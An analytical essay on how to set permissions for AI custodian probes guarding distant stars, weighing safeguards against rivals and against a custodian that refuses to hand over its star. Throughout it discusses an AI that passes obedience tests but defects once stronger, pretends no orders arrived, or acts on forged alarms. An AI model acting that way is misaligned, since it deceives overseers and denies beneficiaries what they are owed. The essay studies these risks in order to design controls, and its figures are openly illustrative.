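Another approach is to send an AI enforcer with the settlers, as in Forethought's nightwatchman proposal. The AI would also let no probe leave a star without a copy of itself. It would need contact with home only to receive changes to the rules, and Forethought accepts that the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving those as the universe expands. Because the AI would have overwhelming power at its star, Forethought wants it to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations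 and the whole future, is well below one.

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* proposes judging any such scheme by whether it is technically possible, politically feasible and sustainable over the long term. It predicts that new space treaties will fail and that new global space agencies will have limited authority over states. If so, a treaty body commanding the probes might be too weak to restrain the state that launched them, and the governments involved would have to rely mostly on their existing powers over companies and launch sites.

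Custody requires much less than government does. Nobody has to collect taxes or settle quarrels at an uninhabited star, and there are no settlers whose interests could diverge from those of people on Earth. The custodian mainly has to wait and then hand over the star when ordered to. But if it has come to want the star for itself, it has more reason to refuse that order than any other. Years of correct reports and prompt obedience on small matters would be little evidence that it would hand over the star.

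### Judging the safeguards

Six safeguards could reduce the danger. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would restrain the three possible custodians. None of these ratings is based on measurement.

| Safeguard | The AI on board | The commanding body | The launching state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several custodians at each site | Moderate, if their faults are independent | Weak, if it commands them all | Moderate, if other states supply some |
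| Split authority | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Expiry dates | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| A default allocation | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| A ban on further launches | Weak, unless something at the site enforces it | Moderate | Strong, if inspectors can enforce it |
| Dismantling on command | Weak | Moderate, if others can give the order | Moderate, if others can give the order |

**Several custodians.** Suppose there are three custodians at a star, each with a 1 in 100 chance of turning disloyal, and any two can stop the third. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least two turn is about 3 in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw that turns all three would raise the total to about 13 in 10,000, with most of the risk coming from that flaw. Different designs would make a shared flaw less likely, but Forethought notes that each new design adds another chance that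 one is faulty. If any single custodian could take over before the others reacted, having three instead of one would raise the risk from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent.

Rulers on Earth use a similar method when they set up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. De Bruin finds in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed, but warns of possible downsides. At another star, the custodians might fight and wreck the place, or agree to divide it among themselves. They would also need enough industry or weaponry to stop one another, which defeats the purpose of sending a dormant seed. They should also arrive together, because Forethought warns that a settlement could outrun or overpower an overseer sent later.

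**Authority could be split** so that different institutions permit building, extend custody and order the release. This would prevent the commanding body from quietly enlarging its role, but it would do little against an AI that had stopped taking orders. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion last because their leaders share power with military commanders, and that years of fighting together make those deals credible. Rival governments would have no such history, so each would need a power that the others couldn't take away, such as its own part of the command key.

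The drawback is deadlock, but the rules can determine its effect. If any one of seven parties could suspend construction and five had to agree before it resumed, disagreement would leave the custodian weaker. A party allied with an approaching rival could abuse the right to suspend construction, so that right shouldn't cover basic repairs or reporting.

**Expiry dates.** Intelsat, MacAskill's example of a temporary arrangement, shows that a deadline can work even if it slips. The interim agreements of 1964 gave an American company, Comsat, a majority share and the job of managing the satellite system. They set a target of 1970 for permanent terms but remained in force until those terms took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements reduced American control, and Comsat later gave up its role as manager. But Comsat needed the other members, because an international telephone network is worth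 little unless other countries connect to it. A custodian with its own mines and power doesn't need its beneficiaries in this way.

The orders must also state what happens on the expiry date. If the commanders lose their authority and the AI carries on as before, nobody can direct it. If the AI shuts down, a rival can take the star. A better plan would end the AI's permissions in stages, first to use force and then to build anything new, until it could only repair, listen and report. A disobedient AI would ignore this, but a commanding body that wanted to keep its armed probes would have to win a new agreement instead of blocking one.

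A default allocation would assign the star automatically after a fixed date, so nobody could prolong custody by refusing every offer. Each party would compare any deal with what it would get under the default, so the default mustn't favour those best able to cause delay. In particular, it should give nothing extra to the commanding body or the launching state.

A default based on wealth would fail that test. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AGI determines permanent property rights over cosmic resources. If that were the default, the richest parties could get that result by stalling. Equal shares for everyone alive at the deadline would be harder to exploit, though populous countries might stall and people born later would get nothing. Reserving part of each system for later generations would reduce the unfairness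 to them. A default that left the star untouched would waste little in the short run, but anyone who wanted a permanent nature reserve could get one by blocking agreement.

The probe must carry the default from launch, and the default must not take effect until a last-minute decision would have had time to arrive. If people have 1,000 years to decide, the default should take effect no earlier than 1,010 years after launch at a star 10 light-years away, and 61,000 years after launch at one 60,000 light-years away. The probe would have to count those years by Earth's clocks, because at 0.99*c* its own clock would record only about 8,500 years during the 60,600-year flight to the farther star. An AI could also pretend that no decision had arrived, so people on Earth should keep sending the decision to any other receivers in the system.

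If custodians were forbidden to launch probes of their own and one stole its star but obeyed the ban, the eventual owners would lose at most one star. But an AI prepared to steal a star would probably break the ban too, unless other custodians could stop it. A ban on launches from our solar system would be easier to enforce because launchers need so much power, and it would keep a launching state from adding more custodians while talks continued. But it would also preserve the lead of whoever launched first and stop anyone from sending inspectors or replacements. Forethought notes that very slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, pose no threat of starting a race. A ban could therefore exempt monitoring probes that can't copy themselves, provided that several governments inspected them before launch.

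The power to order a custodian to dismantle what it had built would let governments reverse a permission they regretted. Other states should be able to give the order, since the launching state might never do so. The order would fail if the AI refused, and a test wouldn't prove that it would obey. Governments could tell a custodian 10 light-years away to dismantle a small part of its swarm and see the result a little over 20 years later, but an AI that expected to grow stronger might comply with the test and refuse later orders once it was stronger.

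Dismantling also can't restore a broken planet, and anyone who stole the codes could order a star's defences dismantled just before an attack. Dismantling a dormant seed would destroy only a workshop, a receiver and some panels. If the star were close to home, governments could replace the seed within decades.

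## Choosing a level for each destination

No safeguard makes a custodian certain to hand over its star, and no set of orders guarantees that the star will still be there for the owners to receive. Whoever drafts the orders has to weigh these dangers against each other for each destination. One way to do it has five steps:

1. Work out the custody period for a short and a long guess at how long the ownership decision will take.
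2. For each level of permission, estimate *L*, the share of the place's value that natural processes would waste in that time.
3. Estimate *p*, the chance that a rival would take the place.
4. Estimate *q*, the chance that the custodian, whether the AI on board or the body that commands it, would keep a place that no rival had taken.
5. Compare the levels, change the estimates to see what reverses the ranking, and choose the lower level if the result is close.

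The lower level wins close calls because people at home can send a probe more permissions later but can't count on taking any back.

The beneficiaries receive the place only if it escapes all three kinds of loss, so on average they receive

share preserved = (1 − *L*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The table leaves out *L* because it is far too small to affect the choice for most stars. The other inputs are invented, because nobody has data on rivals at distant stars or on disobedient custodians.

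| Level | *p* | *q* | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Building | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Armed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Building is the best choice on these numbers, by a small margin. Arming would be better if the armed custodian's *q* were below about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

Building's lead also depends on the doubtful assumption that its industry would keep rivals out. A custodian at this level isn't allowed to use force, so it would have to keep them out some other way, perhaps by occupying the best sites before they land. To beat the dormant seed, building would have to bring *p* below about 0.17, and it might not. Wiblin points out that long-range lasers would be devastating against collector swarms, and a finished swarm would also be a bigger prize than an untouched system. If building left *p* at 0.20, it would preserve 0.75 and come last.

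### Changing the inputs

*p* is the chance that a rival comes multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. The numbers above would follow if a rival came to one star in four and succeeded 80 per cent of the time against a dormant seed, 48 per cent against a builder and 20 per cent against an armed custodian. Changing only the chance that a rival comes can make any of the three levels the best choice.

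| Chance that a rival comes | Dormant | Building | Armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 25 per cent | 0.78 | **0.83** | 0.76 |
| 75 per cent | 0.39 | 0.60 | **0.68** |

Dormancy is best if that chance is below about 12 per cent, and arming is best if it is above about 48 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects a race for the stars and the other expects governments to prevent it.

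Estimates of *q* are even easier to bias. In his talk on whether good values can compete, Carlsmith warns that people who argue for strong control tend to picture their favourite version of it, which may not be the one they get. For a probe, *q* should describe the custodian that a hurried and quarrelling group of governments would probably launch, rather than the one in the design documents.

The estimate must also match the length of custody. A *q* of 0.02 over 1,000 years means a risk of about one in 50,000 a year. If that yearly risk stayed the same for a million years, the custodian would have about a one in 600 million chance of still being obedient at the end. Using the same *q* for both periods therefore assumes that the yearly risk is about a thousand times lower over the longer one.

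### When one fault affects every custodian

The formula gives an average, which can be misleading when one body launches many custodians. If 1,000 building custodians each had a 6 per cent chance of disobeying, and their faults were independent, the beneficiaries would lose close to 6 per cent of the stars. If all 1,000 ran the same AI with the same hidden flaw, the average loss would be the same, but there might be a 94 per cent chance of losing no stars to disobedience and a 6 per cent chance of losing them all.

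Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much the average error of *N* agents varies:

variance of the average = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance for one agent and *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs of agents. Adding agents shrinks only the term divided by *N*. If faults were independent among the 1,000 builders, the share that disobeyed would vary by less than one percentage point around 6 per cent. With a correlation of one half, it would vary by about 17 points, and launching a million more custodians would hardly reduce that.

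The same study found a correlation of about one half in a very different setting. It gave seven language models 64 invented trading decisions and subtracted the part of each decision that followed from the gap between a share's price and its true value. The models had enough of the remainder in common that averaging even an unlimited number of them would have left about half of a single model's variance. More capable models were more alike, and having the same maker made no clear difference.

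That comparison covered only 21 pairs of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models on one set of exam questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

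These results are evidence against assuming that custodians from different makers would fail independently, although wrong answers and bad trades aren't betrayals and companies have since replaced most of these models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting their makers. Governments could give every proposed custodian the same hard cases before launch and count the mistakes they share. This would reveal common errors, such as rejecting a genuine release, but not a betrayal so rare that no test produced one.

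Losses to rivals may be more scattered. Sandberg notes that a group with few resources could give up most targets and send a few very fast probes to the best ones. Such a rival would take some valuable stars and leave the rest. But a rich group, or a rival that copied itself from star to star, could take everything. Some disasters described in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, such as vacuum decay, would destroy every held place regardless of its custodian's orders.

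Suppose that rivals take scattered stars, while custodians of one design either all obey or all disobey. The chance of losing everything is then roughly *q*, or 2 per cent for dormant seeds, 6 per cent for builders and 20 per cent for armed custodians. Beneficiaries who mainly want to avoid ending up with nothing might value half the stars at about 80 per cent as much as all of them, which corresponds to taking the cube root of the share received. On that scale, dormant seeds score 0.91, builders 0.90 and armed custodians 0.79, so dormant seeds now rank first. With a square root, which reflects a milder dislike of total loss, builders stay just ahead.

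### Whether arming deters rivals or provokes them

The invented figures assume that weapons reduce *p* from 0.12 to 0.05. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) gives a reason to expect some reduction even if the custodian never fires. It argues that any interstellar attack is a gamble, because a civilisation dangerous enough to fear could eventually retaliate. Third parties might also punish an attacker, since they wouldn't want to live beside a civilisation that had committed genocide.

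This argument applies poorly to a custodian. A rival that destroyed a lone machine would kill nobody and leave the machine with no means to retaliate. Its allies could retaliate only if they knew who had attacked. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), which surveys game models of interstellar conflict, includes one in which a single civilisation faces many others and the attack is anonymous. Retaliation is much easier to threaten in several of the other models, which have only two players who know each other's location.

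Deterrence also works only if rivals know about the weapons before they launch, so governments would have to announce them and risk starting a race. Suppose better safeguards lowered the armed custodian's *q* to 0.10, so that it preserved 0.86, more than building would. If the announcement then raised its *p* from 0.05 to just above 0.08, building would again preserve more. A general race would also endanger unarmed custodians at other stars, a risk that drafters miss when they apply the formula to one star at a time.

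### Losses that count for more or less than nothing

The formula gives a lost star a value of zero, but the beneficiaries might consider a star kept by its custodian worse than an empty one. Dormancy would score higher than building if a kept star were more than about 1.2 times as bad as a delivered star is good. Arming's score would fall the most, because it has the highest *q*. It would drop from 0.76 to 0.57 if a kept star were exactly as bad as a delivered one is good.

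Rivals might be just as harmful as the custodian, in which case every loss would count equally and the ranking would stay the same. The adjustment therefore depends on whether the custodian or the likely rival would treat the place worse.

A rival might also use the star quite well. A faction that broke an agreement to wait might include some of the beneficiaries and want much the same things as the rest. Losing a star to it would be unfair but wouldn't waste the star. If such a rival delivered more than about 54 per cent of the value the rightful owners would have got, dormancy would again be better than building. For alien rivals, Wiblin suggests asking whether humanity is better than the civilisation that would otherwise have come later. People who are unsure of the answer have less reason to arm a probe against aliens.

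### Three destinations

The custody periods worked out earlier were for probes travelling at 0.99*c* to a star 10 light-years away, a star on the far side of the Milky Way and a galaxy 100 million light-years away. *p* also depends on how long after the probe a rival travelling at 0.999*c* could leave and still arrive first.

| Destination | How much later a rival at 0.999*c* could leave and still arrive first | What would mainly keep rivals out | Level |
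|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby star | 33 days | Inspectors and courts at home | Dormant |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 546 years | Control of launches until the ownership decision | Dormant for a short wait; doubtful for a long one |
| Distant galaxy | 910,000 years | A very fast probe, and control of launches | Dormant until it has read its instructions |

**The nearby star** would have the longest wait relative to its distance, but also the most help. Inspections and the threat of punishment might keep the chance of a rival below the 12 per cent at which building becomes worthwhile. If governments learned that a rival was on its way, they could send builders or guards of their own, arriving about ten years later. They could also send inspectors every century or so, which would make even a million-year wait less hopeless. A watcher that couldn't copy itself would work almost as well here as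 a dormant seed and would have a lower *q*.

**On the far side of the galaxy**, nobody at home could help in time. But if the ownership decision took 1,000 years, the custodian would wait only 394 years for instructions. A rival from Earth travelling at 0.999*c* would arrive during that wait only if it left between 546 and 940 years after the probe. All such launches would take place near home and before the decision, while governments could still prevent them. Weapons would add protection mainly against rivals that had started from somewhere else.

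A million-year decision is much harder to plan for. The custodian would wait for nearly the whole period, and a disobedient probe from any star in the galaxy could reach it. The chance of a rival might then be above 48 per cent, where arming scores best in the table. But the table's *q* of 0.20 would have to hold for a million years where nobody could evict a disobedient custodian. A drafter who can't defend that figure has no good reason to arm the probe, however likely rivals seem. Natural loss makes little difference to the choice, since at a star of ten solar masses it would be about 3 per cent, which would lower the dormant seed's score only from 0.78 to 0.76.

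**At the distant galaxy** there would be no custody period under either guess, as long as someone at home kept sending the instructions. Any rival that mattered would have arrived before the probe, and permission to build or fight during custody would not change that. All three levels therefore have the same *p*, and the one with the lowest *q* is best. The probe should do nothing except build its receiver until it has read its instructions. The owners could order it to build defences in the same message that identified them. If that message never came, the default allocation carried by the probe would apply.

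### Mixed plans

One way to avoid losing everything is to give different custodians different levels. If half the stars had dormant seeds and half had builders of an unrelated design, the average share preserved would be about 0.81, slightly less than with builders alone. If the faults of the two designs were independent, the chance that both would disobey would be about 0.1 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for builders alone.

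This works only if disobedient builders can't reach the dormant half. If they could overrun it, the average would fall to 0.782, below the 0.784 for dormant seeds alone, and the chance of losing everything would return to about 6 per cent. Mixing levels within one galaxy could therefore be worse than sending dormant seeds everywhere. Using different levels in different galaxies is safer, because a breakout in one would take millions of years to reach another, and the owners' instructions might arrive first.

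Another possibility is to arm only a few custodians and keep their locations secret. Sandberg expects hidden information and randomised choices to matter in a race, since a rival that knows the other side's plan can adjust to it. A rival that couldn't tell which stars had armed custodians might avoid them all, so a few weapons could protect many unarmed seeds. But other governments couldn't tell either and would have to treat every custodian as armed, so the plan would create nearly as much alarm as arming every probe.

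### Orders that escalate after an event

A custodian could instead stay dormant and arm itself only after a stated event, such as the arrival of a rival. Suppose again that a rival comes to one star in four, and that the custodian always notices. It arms late, so it loses half of these contests, compared with the 20 per cent it would lose if armed from the start. Its *q* is 0.02 while dormant and 0.20 once armed. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm at a star that no rival visits, then

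share preserved = 0.835 − 0.135*f*

With no false alarms, this order does slightly better than building. It does worse than building if *f* is above about 6 per cent, and worse than staying dormant throughout if *f* is above about 38 per cent. If a false alarm were certain, it would preserve 0.70, less than any of the three fixed levels.

*f* might be low if accidents were the only concern, but a staged attack could push it close to one. The launching state might fake a rival because it wanted armed custodians and couldn't get other governments to agree. Others might fake one because they wanted a war. *First Attack, Final Offensive* includes a model in which a hawkish extremist sets off a conflict with a public message, even though its source is known.

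One forgery could trigger many custodians. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile input can set off every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. Ross and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated market where language models could always see a correct estimate of a share's true value. Models that read ordinary, mixed commentary always traded in the direction that moved the price towards that value. The researchers then gave them commentary claiming, every round, that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With the same reason to distrust the estimate, the three models traded in the right direction only 42, 54 and 68 per cent of the time. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its baseline.

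The obvious defence is to require a second piece of evidence. Suppose that each of two instruments raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects 90 per cent of real rivals. If the custodian acts only when both detect a rival, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent, but the custodian misses 19 per cent of rivals instead of 10. The share preserved rises only from 0.823 to 0.825. The second instrument is still worth having because a forger would have to fool both, though it would not help against an AI that controlled both instruments and wanted an excuse to act.

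The evidence required should also depend on what the alarm permits the custodian to do. Forethought suggests something like this for its guardian AIs, with very strict monitoring for anything that could destroy the universe and looser monitoring for unpaid taxes. A custodian could point its telescope at a faint signal on weak evidence, but it should need much stronger evidence to build a factory, and stronger still to fire. Each alarm should unlock a fixed amount of machinery for a fixed time, so that a series of minor alarms can't lead to a full swarm.

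Silence from home should never count as an attack. It could mean that an enemy had conquered Earth, but it could also mean that a transmitter had broken or that governments had cut its budget. If custodians had orders to arm after 1,000 years without a message, a broken or unfunded transmitter would cause every custodian that relied on it to arm at about the same time.

### Questions for judging a set of orders

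Someone reviewing proposed orders could start with these:

1. Would the orders still make sense if the ownership decision took a thousand times longer than planned?
2. Which rival should each permission stop, and could governments stop it more cheaply before it launched?
3. How high could *q* be before a lower level did better, and has anyone independent of the launching state estimated it?
4. If one custodian disobeyed, how many others would probably do the same, and how many more could it overrun?
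5. What would other governments do once they had read the orders?
6. Would the beneficiaries rather see the place empty than leave it with this custodian, or with the likeliest rival?
7. What is the cheapest way to fake the event that unlocks more power, and who would gain by faking it?
8. Could the beneficiaries take the place back from the custodian at the largest size the orders allow?
9. What will the probe do if it never hears from home?
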